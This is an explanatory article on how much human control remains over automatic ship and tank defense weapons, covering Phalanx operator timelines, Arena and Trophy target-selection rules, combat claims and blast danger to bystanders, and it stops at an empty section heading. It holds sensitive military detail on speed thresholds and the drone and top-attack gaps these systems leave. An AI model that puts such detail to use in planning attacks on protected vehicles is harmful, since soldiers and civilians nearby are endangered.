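The change took the Navy well over a decade. In *Navy Overhauls Phalanx Ship Defense Weapon* (2013), Navy spokesman Lieutenant Kurt Larson said the Navy planned to have every Phalanx in the fleet at Block 1B by fiscal year 2015, at about $4.5 million per conversion. Every gun was then to get the Baseline 2 upgrade by 2019, at $931,000 a kit. Baseline 2 brought a better radar and, according to Defense Industry Daily, software that improves performance against targets on or near the water.

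### A hundred seconds

A boat heading toward a ship at 40 knots from 2 kilometers away takes about 100 seconds to arrive. A missile traveling at 300 meters per second covers the same distance in 6.7 seconds.

The crew can't use all of that time, because they have to stop a boat full of explosives well short of the hull. If the captain wants it stopped at 500 meters, they have a quarter less time.

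| Target | Speed | Time from 2 km to the ship | Time from 2 km to 500 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat at 40 knots | 20 m/s | 100 s | 75 s |
| Boat at 80 knots | 41 m/s | 49 s | 37 s |
| Propeller-driven drone | 50 m/s | 40 s | 30 s |
| Subsonic missile | 300 m/s | 6.7 s | 5 s |

Phalanx fires 3,000 rounds a minute at these targets instead of 4,500, so a burst of 60 rounds, one of the settings FAS lists, lasts 1.2 seconds. That leaves nearly all of the 75 seconds for finding out who is in the boat. The crew can call it by radio, sound the horn, fire a warning burst and watch whether it turns away, none of which would make sense with a missile. If the boat ignores all of this, the crew has learned something about it that its speed and heading did not show.

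Seventy-five seconds is still not long for an organization to respond. Jorgensen and Strub's air defense crews needed most of that time just to identify a friendly aircraft, and far longer to deal with a hostile one. A warship's crew may well have been watching the boat for miles before it turned, but a crew that first notices it at 2 kilometers could run out of time.

### Drones at close range

A crew may still not know a slow drone's purpose when they destroy it. In December 2023 the destroyer USS *Mason* shot down an attack drone that was heading toward her. Correll (2023) reported in *USS Mason takes down drone for at least the second time* that officials were not sure the ship was its target. The crew fired in self-defense without knowing, which was reasonable because waiting for proof would have meant letting the drone begin its dive. The ambiguity remains even with a person at the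 controls, who has to decide how much of it to accept.

Ships often use weapons other than Phalanx against such drones. The *Thomas Hudner* used its 5-inch deck gun in 2025, and Faram, in *Why the Navy Loves to SWATT*, describes how the crew of another destroyer, USS *Sterett*, did the same in a 2023 exercise. One sailor kept the gun on the target with a joystick, and another pressed the firing button on a touchscreen when ordered. They shot down two drones with ten shells.

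The Navy is also adding a smaller gun for this work, the Mk 38 Mod 4. A sailor on deck aimed the original Mk 38, a 25 mm gun, by hand. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 38*, the Navy's top admiral asked in 2003 for a cheap remote-controlled gun to use against small boats, and ships began to receive one in 2005. The Mod 4 has a 30 mm cannon with a heavy machine gun on top. Kunstmann (2026), in *NSWCDD delivers next-generation MK 38 defense system*, reports that it can fire shells that burst in the air. An operator works it from a console, using a camera mounted elsewhere on the ship. The gun also connects to Aegis, the combat system that links a destroyer's radars and weapons. In a July 2022 test, it tracked and engaged targets on the water and in the air.

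Kunstmann explains that separating the camera from the gun in the previous version of the Mk 38 let operators look around without moving the weapon and made them less likely to alert an adversary. Phalanx carries its camera on the gun mount, so an operator who wants to look closely at a fishing boat has to point a loaded cannon at the people aboard, who may do something alarming in response.

According to *Navy Destroyer Packs New 'Piggy-Backed' Point Defense System* (Trevithick, 2026), the destroyer USS *Mustin* received the first Mod 4 in 2024 and still appeared to be the only ship with one in September 2026. The U.S. Navy (2026) published a photograph of the gun firing in the South China Sea in April, and the UK Defence Journal reported another live-fire exercise in the Indian Ocean in August. *The US Navy Is Upgrading Its Destroyer Deck Guns* (Kantor, 2026) reports that the Navy has ordered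 22 and plans to fit them to most of its newer destroyers. Neither Kunstmann nor Trevithick describes a mode in which the gun fires by itself.

### Many drones at once

The table gives the time for one target. If eight drones arrive together and the crew wants to stop all of them before they come within 500 meters, a single Phalanx operator has 30 seconds for the whole group, or less than 4 seconds per drone to turn the gun, look, decide and fire. The camera's narrow view covers only 70 meters at 2 kilometers, so the operator has to examine widely spaced drones one at a time.

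On this arithmetic, large attacks should push navies toward automatic fire, and they have certainly changed what navies buy. Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy deploys unconfirmed new short-range launcher on Arleigh Burke destroyer* links a launcher photographed on USS *Carl M. Levin* in March 2026 to the threat of saturation attacks. Trevithick lists small interceptors, lasers, microwave weapons and jammers. Naval News' *U.S. Navy Details Destroyer Modifications to Fill Cruiser Gap* reports that the crew of the aircraft carrier USS *Gerald R. Ford* trained to use the ship's close-in weapons against missiles and drones before one deployment to the Red Sea.

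But adding weapons doesn't necessarily reduce human control. An interceptor that reaches a drone 10 kilometers away gives the crew more time to decide, since a drone flying at 50 meters per second takes more than three minutes to cover that distance. None of these reports mentions a navy letting its guns fire automatically at slow drones. The mixed attack on three American destroyers in May 2026 ought to be the best test, but officials didn't say which mode the guns were in.

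The means to shift toward automatic fire have existed for a long time. Martin listed autonomous operation in 2007, and FAS, on a page last updated in 2003, describes a version of Phalanx in which the ship's command system controls the gun's sensors, mode and firing doctrine. Both sources predate the recent drone attacks, so they can't show a response to those attacks. But they suggest that a navy might be able to make the shift by changing settings, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

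Two current changes may reduce the operator's role without anyone announcing a new policy. The Navy is replacing Phalanx on its destroyers with launchers for the Rolling Airframe Missile, the self-steering weapon that SeaRAM also fires, so operators will lose the ability to cut short a burst. The other change concerns the Mod 4, whose guns, Trevithick points out, don't appear to have their own cameras, so it isn't clear how several of them could aim at different targets at once. Trevithick suggests that aiming them by radar through Aegis would be a big advance against drones. This would make the operator's job easier, but an operator who relies on the radar may fire at a drone without having seen a picture of it.

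### What the operator adds

Most of the evidence fits the explanation that navies keep a person in control of these shots because ambiguous targets require human judgment and slow ones allow time for it. The Navy used its man-in-the-loop system for targets that can't be identified by their motion, and left missiles to the automatic rules.

The two reasons don't always apply together. A friendly jet flying low toward the ship is fast and ambiguous, which is why some captains have kept the gun out of automatic mode. A floating mine is slow and, once someone has recognized it, unambiguous, yet the operator handles it too, according to the Navy's fact file. Time seems to matter more than ambiguity, since a person decides when there is time, and otherwise the navy either accepts the ambiguity or leaves the automatic mode off.

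The designers may not really have had a choice about using an operator in 1999. Phalanx's radar rules could not pick out a hostile boat, and a video tracker can follow a shape without identifying it, so they needed a person to recognize the target. Learned image recognition could take over some of that work, and only then would keeping the operator be fully a choice.

A skeptic can reply that the operator adds little even now. An operator who sees a blurred warm shape beside a symbol the combat system has already marked as hostile will probably press the button. The sailor on the *Sterett* with a finger over the screen was waiting for an order and had no reason to form an opinion about the target. The frigate simulation by Vallières and colleagues also showed that people watching a screen can miss a change even when they have time to act on it.

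The reply is convincing about the operator who presses the button but weaker about the rest of the crew. The officer who gives the order may know that the boat has ignored two radio calls, that a fishing fleet works these waters every morning, or that one of the ship's own helicopters is due back. The infrared picture supplies only a few of the cues that air defense staff relied on in Liebhaber and Feher's study. The crew can also wait and look again if they have 75 seconds, but not if they have 5. How much judgment a person adds therefore depends on how much of this information reaches the officer, and on whether that officer is dealing with one boat or eight drones.

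## Drozd, Arena and Trophy: how a tank stops an incoming rocket

A vehicle's active protection system (APS) has to select targets automatically because the crew has less than half a second to react to a rocket fired from across a street. A Phalanx operator, by comparison, may have 75 seconds to study a suspicious boat. The APS uses rules similar to Phalanx's tests for missiles: the object must be approaching, about to hit, and moving at a speed between two limits. These rules work better on land than at sea because almost nothing harmless flies straight at a tank as fast as a rocket, while a friendly jet can fly toward a ship as fast as a missile.

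### Drozd and the speed limits

Soviet designers had worked on protecting tanks from shaped charges since the 1960s. Two projects, Veer and Azot, came before Drozd ("thrush"), according to *Как комплекс "Арена-М" поможет защитить танк от дронов* (2026), an article in the Russian government newspaper Российская газета. The KBP design bureau developed Drozd in 1977 and 1978, and by most accounts it was the first active protection system to enter service.

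Drozd had a Doppler radar, which measures an object's speed from the change in frequency of its echo. For a radar of frequency *f* and an object approaching at speed *v*, the change is 2*vf/c*, where *c* is the speed of light. Drozd's radar worked at 24.5 gigahertz, and the system responded only to objects moving at 70 to 700 meters per second:

2 × 70 m/s × 24.5 GHz ÷ 300,000,000 m/s ≈ 11 kHz

2 × 700 m/s × 24.5 GHz ÷ 300,000,000 m/s ≈ 114 kHz

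A single electronic filter that passes only the frequencies between these two values would apply both speed limits. 1970s electronics could therefore have implemented the rule easily, though they could not have recognized a rocket by its shape.

When an object passed, the computer timed the launch of a 19-kilogram, 107 mm projectile. Its warhead burst when the incoming round was about 7 meters away and threw out 3-gram slugs. The fragments also endangered soldiers on foot beside the tank.

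The Soviet army abandoned the Drozd project, but the naval infantry took it up. Its landing craft had trouble carrying the newer T-72, and adding Drozd to about 250 old T-55s in 1981 and 1982 cost much less than designing a new tank. The naval infantry then stored these tanks to keep the system secret.

Accounts of Drozd's success use the number 80 in two different senses. One is that it stopped 80 percent of the rocket-propelled grenades fired at it in Afghanistan. The other is that it raised a tank's survival rate by 80 percent in tests there. Suppose a tank without Drozd survives an attack with probability *s*, and Drozd stops a fraction *k* of the rockets. The protected tank survives with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)*k*, so an 80 percent rise in survival means

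*k* = 0.8*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)

If half of unprotected tanks survive, Drozd has to stop 80 percent of the rockets to achieve the claimed rise in survival, and the two claims agree. If 30 percent survive, it has to stop only 34 percent for the same rise.

Neither figure comes with a count of attacks. Afghanistan has no coast, and nearly all the tanks with Drozd belonged to the naval infantry, so probably only a handful fought there. Drozd also covered only about 60 degrees at the front of the turret. If rockets came equally from all sides and Drozd stopped 80 percent of those in that sector, it would have stopped about 13 percent overall. A crew that turned its turret toward the danger would have done better, but crews often don't know where that is in an ambush.

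### Arena's ring of charges

Arena came from another design bureau, KBM in Kolomna. It throws a charge upward and attacks the rocket from above, whereas Drozd fired its projectile out to meet the rocket. *Arena-E Active Protection System*, a Russian arms-catalogue entry for the export version, describes a ring of 22 to 28 charges in silos around the turret and a radar that scans the whole protected sector at once.

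The commander switches Arena on from a control panel, and from then on it works automatically. The radar detects an approaching object at 50 meters, tracks it and sends data on its motion to the computer. The computer picks the charge that covers that direction and calculates when to fire it. At that moment the charge flies out and explodes, sending a directed spray of fragments into the rocket's path. The reaction takes 0.07 seconds.

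Arena's 22 charges protect an arc of 220 degrees, so each has to cover at least 10 degrees. Neighboring charges cover overlapping areas, which lets Arena intercept more than one rocket from the same direction.

| Speed of the munition | Time from 50 m to the tank | Distance covered in the 0.07 s reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 120 m/s, a slow grenade | 0.42 s | 8 m |
| 300 m/s, a guided missile | 0.17 s | 21 m |
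| 700 m/s, Arena's upper limit | 0.07 s | 49 m |

The last row suggests a reason for the upper speed limit. At 700 meters per second, a munition covers almost 50 meters while Arena reacts, so a faster one would arrive before the charge went off. Drozd had the same limit with different equipment, so the close match between the distance covered and the 50 meters available may be partly luck. The limit excludes the solid darts that tank guns fire at more than twice that speed, and Российская газета acknowledges that even the current version can't deal with them effectively.

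According to the *Arena-E Active Protection System* entry, Arena also ignores bullets, splinters, small shells, and anything that is moving away or going to miss. Speed alone can't exclude all of these, because many rifle bullets leave the barrel faster than 700 meters per second but drop below that after a few hundred meters, and a splinter can have any speed. The computer presumably also uses the strength of the radar echo, since a bullet reflects much less than a rocket.

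The catalogue mentions one manual control, which lets the commander fire the charges by hand in an emergency. It is very unlikely to be meant for a missile in flight, which covers the last 50 meters in less time than most people need to press a button in response to a signal. Arena is ready for another attack after 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, so it could fire a second time before a person had judged the first shot.

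### Why Arena found so few buyers

Rossiyskaya Gazeta dates the first Arena to the early 1980s. The need for it became obvious in Chechnya, where the Russian army lost more than 200 armored vehicles in the fighting that began in late 1994, many to grenades fired from buildings. Arena stopped a guided missile in a demonstration at the Kubinka proving ground in early 1995, and the public saw it on a T-80 tank in 1997. It had still not gone into large-scale production by 2011.

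Arena also sold poorly abroad. In 1998 the American company General Dynamics Land Systems proposed building it under license for American and Turkish tanks. In 2007 South Korea signed an agreement worth about $27.5 million to fit the export version to its new K2 tank. Neither the proposal nor the agreement led to a large foreign fleet equipped with Arena.

This was largely because of money. The export version cost about $300,000 per tank. The Russian army was so short of time and funds that most of the tanks it sent into Chechnya lacked even explosive reactive armor, which is much simpler. Soldiers on foot also had to stay 20 to 30 meters from the tank, which was difficult in street fighting.

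Российская газета also argues that the West was indifferent because NATO's generals expected tanks to fight other tanks head-on, and interceptors are almost useless against tank shells. Israel's tanks mainly faced ambushes by men firing rocket-propelled grenades and guided missiles, which an APS can stop. The argument is consistent with Israel being the first country to install such systems widely. It explains Russia's own delay less well, because Russia had seen in Grozny what ambushes could do to tanks.

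### What Arena-M has done in Ukraine

Arena-M replaces the single radar on the roof with several smaller ones around the turret, and it carries fewer interceptors. At an arms fair in February 2025, a KBM representative showed Petrov a model with twelve interceptors, six on each side (*IDEX 2025*). Small explosive motors turn each interceptor toward the threat after launch. The representative said that the radars didn't face the rear, but Российская газета reports that Arena-M has a view in all directions.

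Until 2026 nearly all the evidence for Arena-M came from people who were selling it. European Security & Defence's *Russian industry continues development of key land warfare systems* (2025) relays an April 2023 statement by the maker's parent company that tests against captured foreign munitions had confirmed the system's effectiveness. In 2025 Russia's arms export agency released footage of two interceptions, one of a grenade on a flat path and one of a missile from above, according to *Russian Arena-M Active Protection Shown to Intercept Anti-tank Missiles* (2025). Because the agency could choose which tests to show, the footage proves that Arena-M can work but doesn't show how often it does.

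*Танки на «Арене»* (Степовой, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Russian troops had received T-72B3A tanks with Arena-M. The tanks first went into combat later that month in the Donetsk region. Ukrainian footage showed drones hitting one of them while its APS did not react, and early reports called the system a failure.

Vranic and Barton reached a different conclusion for the defense intelligence company Janes in *Russian tank observed for first time likely using Arena-M APS against UAV*. They examined a video from Ukraine's border guards that shows three of the tanks. As a drone approaches the first tank, a blast goes upward, which suggests an interceptor leaving its silo rather than a drone hitting the tank. The tank then drives on, leaving burning debris behind it. They judge that Arena-M probably destroyed the drone. Other drones appear to have destroyed the tank later.

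This is better evidence than anything from the maker, because the video came from the side trying to destroy the tank. 24 Канал's *Російський танк навчили відбивати FPV*, a Ukrainian report from August, also accepts that Arena-M intercepted drones at the front, and points to footage of a tank with empty interceptor cells. A tank that has used up its interceptors would look the same as one whose system doesn't work, so the footage in the first reports may show only the end of an engagement.

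Arena-M's success rate is still unknown. On 7 August, Российская газета acknowledged that there was no overall data yet on the system's combat use and that testing was still revealing faults to fix.

### How Trophy selects a target

The Israeli company Rafael makes Trophy, which the Israeli army calls Windbreaker. According to ynet's *הטנק כבר לא מחכה לפגיעה* (2026), Trophy detects a threat, calculates whether it is about to hit, and intercepts it in the air.

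Four flat radar panels on the turret cover all directions. Each panel steers its beam electronically, so it can switch between directions without waiting for an antenna to turn. Phalanx's search radar takes two-thirds of a second for each sweep, which is longer than a grenade fired from across the street takes to hit.

Once the radar has a track, the computer works out the object's direction, its angle of approach, the time left before impact and what kind of weapon it is. Rafael doesn't publish its classification method, but an object's motion alone provides a lot of information. A shell loses speed from the moment it leaves the barrel, a rocket may speed up while its motor burns, and a guided missile makes small corrections to its course. The type matters because the computer has to predict where the warhead will be when the interceptor goes off.

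The prediction of a hit is mostly geometry. If an unguided rocket is at distance *R* and its path points away from the center of the tank by an angle *θ*, it will pass the center at a distance of

*b* = *R* sin *θ*

When a rocket is 100 meters away, an error of one degree in its measured path shifts the predicted point of impact by 1.7 meters. That is about half the width of a tank, so a rocket heading for the center can appear to be a near miss. At 30 meters the same error shifts the prediction by only half a meter, but a rocket flying at 200 meters per second covers the 70 meters in between in 0.35 seconds, so a computer that waits for the better prediction loses most of the time it has to act.

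Failing to fire at a rocket that will hit the tank can kill the crew, whereas firing at a near miss uses up one interceptor and creates some danger outside the tank. A sensible designer would therefore leave a wide margin and fire at some rockets that would have passed close by. Guided missiles need an even wider margin because they can turn. Phalanx checks whether a missile could turn toward the ship, but Trophy's rule for missiles isn't public.

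If the computer predicts a hit, one of two rotating launchers on either side of the turret swings toward the threat. The interceptor is a set of small explosively formed penetrators, metal plates that an explosion shapes into fast slugs. The slugs fly in a tight pattern that covers a small area just in front of the rocket, and break up the rocket or disrupt the jet from its shaped charge. Rafael chose a narrow pattern partly to protect nearby soldiers. Newer versions reload automatically.

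The computer also extends the rocket's track backward to find the shooter's position, which it gives to the crew and can send to other vehicles. The same one-degree error shifts that position by 3.5 meters for a shooter 200 meters away, perhaps the difference between two windows, and by 52 meters at 3 kilometers.

On 20 March 2011, someone fired a missile at a tank near the Gaza fence. The tank's Trophy system detected the launch, calculated that the missile would miss, and did not fire an interceptor, all without input from the crew. It also gave the crew the launch position, which they decided to attack.

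In a town, the tank's return fire may well be more dangerous than the interception. A tank shell fired at the wrong window can kill everyone in the room. The crew has more time to decide whether to fire back than the interception allowed, but a computer supplies the attacker's location, and a crew that has just survived a rocket may be unwilling to question it.

### What the crew can change

The KBM representative told Petrov that the commander switches Arena-M on or off from a small panel in the turret, and that everything else happens without a person. Arena-M has no equivalent of Phalanx's manual mode. Trophy's sequence, as ynet describes it, also has no step at which the crew approves the interception.

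The commander can therefore decide when the tank needs protection and whether to leave the system on when soldiers get out. Engineers, not the commander, decided years earlier which objects count as rockets, how near a miss has to be before the system fires, and which interceptor it uses. The army accepted those decisions when it certified the system. Israel completed Trophy's safety certification in 2010.

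The crew's options after a launch depend on the distance. A missile fired from 3 kilometers away at 300 meters per second takes 10 seconds to arrive. In that time, a crew that notices the missile can reverse behind a building, release smoke, or switch off the APS because soldiers are standing beside the tank. These actions can affect whether the APS fires, but the APS aims and times any shot itself. A grenade fired from 50 meters away arrives too soon for the crew to do anything.

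### Counting Trophy's interceptions

Israel signed its first production contract for Trophy in 2007 and declared the system operational in August 2009. Trophy made its first combat interception on 1 March 2011, when it stopped a missile fired at a Merkava tank near the Gaza border. Another followed in August 2012.

Trophy's first large test was the Gaza war of 2014. Israel reported more than a dozen interceptions, including of guided Kornet missiles and RPG-29 rockets, and no damage to any tank. A Palestinian group published a video of its own RPG-29 attack in which Trophy appears to stop the rocket. The video is good evidence for that interception, since the group had no reason to make the system look good, but it can't establish a success rate.

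By 2016, accounts of the same war spoke of dozens of events without a hit on a protected vehicle or a false alarm. The difference between a dozen and dozens matters. A system that stops 85 percent of attacks has a 14 percent chance of stopping twelve in a row:

0.85¹² ≈ 0.14

The chance of 36 in a row is 0.3 percent. A system that fails fairly often could therefore produce the smaller count, but the larger one would be strong evidence of a more reliable system. "Events" may include rockets that Trophy tracked and correctly left alone, which would explain why the number grew.

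Tzally Greenberg (2026), in *New Trophy deal expands defensive suite's Leopard 2 A8 tank user base*, reports the Israeli military's own estimate that Trophy intercepted thousands of Kornet missiles and rocket-propelled grenades in the war that began in October 2023, with a success rate of about 85 percent. The estimate doesn't give separate rates for Gaza and Lebanon.

| Who gave the figure | Figure | What it covers |
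|---|---|---|
| Israel | More than a dozen interceptions, no tank damaged | Gaza war, 2014 |
| Rafael | Success rate above 95 percent | Trials of a lighter version, 2018 |
| Israeli Defense Ministry | More than 90 percent of attacks stopped | Trials on a German tank, 2021 |
| Rafael | 500,000 hours of operational use | All use up to 2024, with no success rate |
| Israeli military | Thousands of interceptions, about 85 percent | The war that began in 2023 |

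The combat figure is lower than the two from trials, which makes it more believable. Engineers in a trial choose the rockets and know the system is working, whereas in a war mud and shrapnel damage the radar panels, buildings block their view, and several attackers may fire together.

Rafael's production was also large enough to make thousands of interceptions possible. By 2023 it was making about 500 interceptors a month, or 12,000 over two years, though some of these went to other countries or into storage.

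Even so, nobody outside the army can check the percentage, which depends on what counted as an attack. The total may or may not include rockets that Trophy calculated would miss the tank, and the army may have left out tanks whose system was off or broken. If the figures are right, 2,000 interceptions at 85 percent would mean about 350 munitions got through. Many of those would not have destroyed a tank, because a munition that gets past Trophy still has to penetrate the armor.

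Outside observers have mostly added detail about what Trophy doesn't intercept. Российская газета's *Комплекс активной защиты "Арена-М" показывает себя лучше зарубежных аналогов* (2026) quotes Yuri Lyamin, an analyst at a Moscow research center who had watched footage from Israel's invasion of Lebanon. He said that Trophy intercepted guided missiles but didn't react to approaching FPV drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. The article promotes Arena-M, and a few videos can't support its claim that the Russian system is better. But the observation about drones is plausible for a system that filters out slow objects. Drones had already damaged several Israeli tanks in October 2023, and the army's 85 percent figure covers only missiles and rockets.

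### Buyers, and the American systems that lost

The US Army could have had Trophy much earlier. In 2006 a Pentagon office wanted to try it on Stryker armored vehicles bound for Iraq, but the Army preferred to wait for Quick Kill, which the American company Raytheon was developing. Quick Kill launches a small missile upward that then directs its blast down at the rocket. It destroyed a rocket-propelled grenade in a test in February 2006, and a general told Congress that it could be on a vehicle by about 2008.

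The Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, compared fifteen systems in 2006 and 2007 and judged Trophy the most mature. It found that parts of the radar for Raytheon's Quick Kill were unfinished and that testing of the whole system had stopped while the company redesigned the warhead. The Army had real objections to Trophy, including its weight, power demand and risk to civilians. But Raytheon was still preparing Quick Kill for formal government trials at the end of 2012, and the Army never fielded it.

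Iron Curtain, made by the American company Artis, intercepted rockets closer to the vehicle than any of its rivals did. A radar detected the rocket, and an optical sensor then tracked it to within a centimeter. When the rocket was inches from the vehicle, the countermeasure fired straight down or up at it, so that the warhead burned without exploding. Artis announced a perfect score in government tests in 2013, but the Army dropped the system in August 2018 after trials on the Stryker. Officials said that it was generally able to hit its targets but was not mature enough. Besides stopping rockets on a test range, such a system has to survive heat, vibration and ordinary maintenance.

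By then the Army had chosen Trophy for its tanks. It signed a contract worth $193 million in June 2018, and by January 2021 it had about 400 systems, enough for the tanks of four armored brigades.

Germany agreed in 2021 to buy Trophy for 17 Leopard 2 tanks and received the first of them in October 2024. A contract for 123 new Leopard 2A8s followed that December. Tzally Greenberg reports that in January 2026 Rafael announced a €300 million deal to fit Trophy to the Leopard 2A8s of Lithuania, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic and Croatia. Britain has moved more cautiously, selecting Trophy for assessment on its Challenger 3 tank in 2021 and signing a contract in 2023 to install and test a small number before equipping the rest.

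Lighter vehicles are harder to protect, since Trophy's full version weighs 820 kilograms. This created an opportunity for Iron Fist, an Israeli system that launches a small explosive projectile toward the rocket. The projectile explodes near the rocket, and the blast sets off the warhead or knocks the rocket off course. The projectile's casing burns up, so it throws out few fragments.

Israel approved Iron Fist for a troop carrier in 2009 but stopped paying for it the following year. In 2012 the Defense Ministry tried to combine its interceptor with Trophy's radar, but Iron Fist's maker refused to work under Rafael. The US Army picked Iron Fist for trials in 2016, mainly for its light weight, but the Bradley fighting vehicle couldn't supply enough power and some interceptions failed. A redesigned version reportedly stopped 70 percent of attacks, and the Army planned to equip a brigade with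 it in 2025.

That 70 percent is lower than any of Trophy's figures, but the tests may have used harder targets, so the figures don't show which system is better. Israel has since returned to Iron Fist. Globes' *IDF unveils Eitan APC protected by Iron Fist* (2026) reported in September that the army had shown its Eitan troop carrier with the system, and The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to equip combat engineering vehicles with Iron Fist active protection system* describes plans to install it on engineering vehicles too.

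### Slow birds and slow drones

An active protection system's engagement rules have to exclude everything around a tank that isn't a weapon. Drozd and Arena do this mostly by engaging only objects moving within a set range of speeds.

| Object | Typical speed | Between 70 and 700 m/s? |
|---|---|---|
| Running person | 5 m/s | No |
| Bird | 10–20 m/s | No |
| Car on a highway | 30 m/s | No |
| Small quadcopter drone | 15–40 m/s | No |
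| Rocket-propelled grenade | 100–300 m/s | Yes |
| Anti-tank guided missile | 150–300 m/s | Yes |
| Solid dart from a tank gun | 1,500 m/s or more | No |

The minimum target speed of 70 meters per second protects people without requiring the computer to recognize them. Nobody can run, ride or drive that fast through a battlefield, so the system won't select a soldier or a cyclist as its target even if its other tests fail. Hit prediction then removes most fast objects that don't endanger the tank. Together the two rules leave very little besides weapons, which makes Israel's claim of no false alarms in 2014 easier to believe.

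The same limit excludes small drones, because they fly at the speed of birds and cars. When engineers wrote these rules in the 1970s, hardly any weapons approached a tank at 20 meters per second, so the lower limit excluded almost no real threats. But cheap attack drones now threaten tanks in Ukraine more than missiles do.

The makers can lower the limit, and evidently have with Arena-M. Calibre Defence reports that Arena-M's designers told the Russian defense minister in February 2024 that they were adapting it to loitering munitions, drones that circle before they attack, and suggests that software changes might be enough for smaller drones too. The Российская газета article that quotes Lyamin refers to an "anti-drone" mode. It is unclear how this mode fits with the simple on-off switch that the KBM representative described to Petrov. The commander may have gained a second setting since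 then, or the system may change modes by itself.

With a lower speed limit, the computer needs a better way to tell drones from other slow objects. If 1,000 harmless slow objects, such as birds and debris, came toward a tank in a day and the computer mistook 1 percent of them for drones, it would fire ten of the about twelve interceptors that Arena-M carries. Each mistake would also set off an explosion close to anyone near the tank. A small drone's radar echo is weak, much like a bird's, so making the radar more sensitive makes such mistakes more likely.

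Attacks from above pose a separate problem, which has more to do with angle than speed. Designers built the early systems for rockets on fairly flat paths, and a radar or launcher that covers the horizon well may cover the sky poorly. The makers of Trophy and Arena-M say their systems can stop missiles that dive on the roof, where a tank's armor is thinnest. Российская газета, however, says that Arena-M's ability to stop weapons from above, including drones, needs further study.

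## The danger to soldiers and bystanders near a protected vehicle

When an APS intercepts a rocket, it sets off an explosion within meters of the vehicle and often of people. Soldiers learn to look behind them before firing a rocket launcher, because its exhaust can kill, but an APS fires without anyone checking who is nearby. The Congressional Research Service's *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts* (2016) quotes a Congressional Budget Office study of this danger. Most systems then in development used explosive interceptors, which the budget office considered more worrying because they have to launch without human intervention. The United States and Israel had tended to choose interceptors that reduced the danger to people outside the vehicle but did not eliminate it.

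### Fragments, blast, debris and radar

Fragments usually reach farthest. If a charge throws *N* fragments evenly in all directions, the average number that hit a person with frontal area *A* at distance *R* is *NA* ÷ 4π*R*². Take 1,000 fragments, purely as an example, and a person who presents half a square meter:

1,000 × 0.5 m² ÷ (4π × (10 m)²) ≈ 0.4 hits at 10 m

1,000 × 0.5 m² ÷ (4π × (30 m)²) ≈ 0.04 hits at 30 m

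Tripling the distance makes a hit nine times less likely but never impossible, so any danger distance depends on how much risk an army accepts.

Blast weakens quickly with distance. The distance at which it reaches a given pressure grows only with the cube root of the explosive's mass, so a charge has to be eight times as heavy to produce the same pressure twice as far away. Walls make the blast more dangerous by reflecting it back into the street.

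The incoming warhead adds its own fragments and blast if it goes off. Trophy is meant to disable the warhead without detonating it, but the news site Breaking Defense notes that some test videos show fireballs. A warhead that doesn't explode still falls to the ground, perhaps with live explosive inside, and so does an interceptor that fails to go off. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons testing office, named dud interceptors as a main cause of Iron Fist's low interception rate in its first American trials. A dud could injure anyone who picks it up after a battle.

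Radar is probably the smallest danger. Geibel (1997), in *Learning From Their Mistakes*, an article for the US Army's armor magazine, gives Arena's entire power consumption as 1 kilowatt. Suppose the radar radiated all of that into a quarter of the full sphere around it. Its intensity would fall to 10 watts per square meter, the usual international guideline for long public exposure at such frequencies, at

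√(4 × 1,000 W ÷ (4π × 10 W/m²)) ≈ 5.6 m

The real distance is shorter, because the computer uses some of the power and the transmitter wastes more. Trophy steers a narrower beam, which is more intense but points in any one direction only part of the time. Rafael's *TROPHY APS*, a sales brochure, claims low radiation without giving a figure.

### Harm that the rocket would have done anyway

Without an active protection system (APS), a rocket fired at a tank might explode against it and hurt soldiers and bystanders nearby. An interception moves the explosion away from the tank, which helps some of those people and endangers others.

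NATIBO's *Collaborative Point Paper on Active Protection Systems* (2006), a US-Canadian survey of published material, describes Trophy as intercepting rockets 10 to 30 meters from the vehicle. That range is not a safe distance for people. If the warhead explodes 20 meters from the tank, a soldier close to the rocket's path and 5 meters from the tank would be 15 meters from the explosion instead of 5, and fragments would be about nine times less likely to hit the soldier. A shopkeeper on the same side, close to the path and 25 meters from the tank, would be 5 meters from the explosion instead of 25, and fragments would be about 25 times more likely to hit. Both are better off if the interceptor stops the warhead from exploding, unless the interceptor itself hits them.

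US Army officials told the Congressional Research Service that an incoming munition may do much more damage to its surroundings than the small interceptor. That is plausible for a rocket on course to hit. But firing the interceptor adds most of the danger if the rocket would have missed the tank and landed in an empty field, and all of it if there was no rocket.

Explosive reactive armor, an older tank defense, also detonates when a rocket hits it, and a U.S. Army budget document lists its blast as a hazard to soldiers on foot. DOT&E notes that Trophy replaces reactive tiles on parts of the Abrams tank, so it removes some of that hazard while adding its own.

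### What makers and armies have published

| System | What stops the rocket | Published claim about people nearby | Who made the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drozd | Fragments from a projectile | Too dangerous to soldiers on foot | Later accounts of its service |
| Arena | Fragments sprayed from above | Danger zone of 20–30 m for infantry | Geibel, citing a Russian magazine |
| Trophy | A tight group of metal slugs | Less than 1 percent risk of harm | Rafael |
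| Iron Fist | Blast from a small projectile | Few fragments, because the casing burns up | Descriptions of the design |
| Iron Curtain | A charge fired up or down beside the vehicle | Much less danger to soldiers and civilians | Artis, its maker |
| Quick Kill | A small missile that directs its blast down | Less damage to surroundings than Trophy | US Army in 2006, before the design was finished |
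| Active Defence System | A charge that works close to the vehicle | Less damage to surroundings | Rheinmetall, its German maker |

None of these claims comes from an independent test with published results, and only the claim about Arena gives a distance. Geibel's only reference is a 1996 article in *Military Parade*, a magazine that promoted Russian arms, so the figure probably came from the manufacturer. Geibel doesn't explain why the figure is a range, or whether a soldier behind the tank would be safer than one in front of it. A cautious reader would treat everywhere within 30 meters of the tank as dangerous. Soldiers would then have nowhere safe to walk between tanks in a column less than 60 meters apart.

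A Rafael official gave Breaking Defense the 1 percent figure for harm to nearby troops or civilians and said it holds even if the warhead goes off. The article doesn't define "nearby" or say whether the risk applies to each person or to each interception. Combat experience alone could hardly have established it. To be 95 percent confident that the risk is below 1 percent, Rafael would need about 300 interceptions in a row with someone nearby and nobody hurt:

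0.99²⁹⁸ ≈ 0.05

Israel had reported only dozens of events by 2016. The estimate must therefore rest largely on range tests and calculations. These may be good, but outsiders can't check them. Rafael also told the Congressional Research Service that independent tests had proved the risk minimal. Army officials replied that only Israeli safety boards had approved Trophy.

### How the design moves the danger

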